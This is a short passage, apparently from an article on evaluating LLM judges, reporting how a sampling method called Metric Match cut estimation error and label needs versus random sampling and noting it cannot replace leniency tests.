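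The researchers tested Metric Match with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, labelling 5 to 50 answers each time. Its average error was 18.7% lower than with random sampling, and it needed about a third fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. The advantage is less dependable in a single use, since Metric Match beat random sampling in only 53.8% of trials. It helped most with very small samples, and with 50 labels it did about as well as random sampling.

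Metric Match estimates how closely a judge's scores follow people's, mostly with correlations, so it can't replace the tests for leniency. A developer with 30 labels could use Metric Match to rule out a judge that clearly disagrees with people, then spend the remaining budget testing the other judges on wrong and vague answers.
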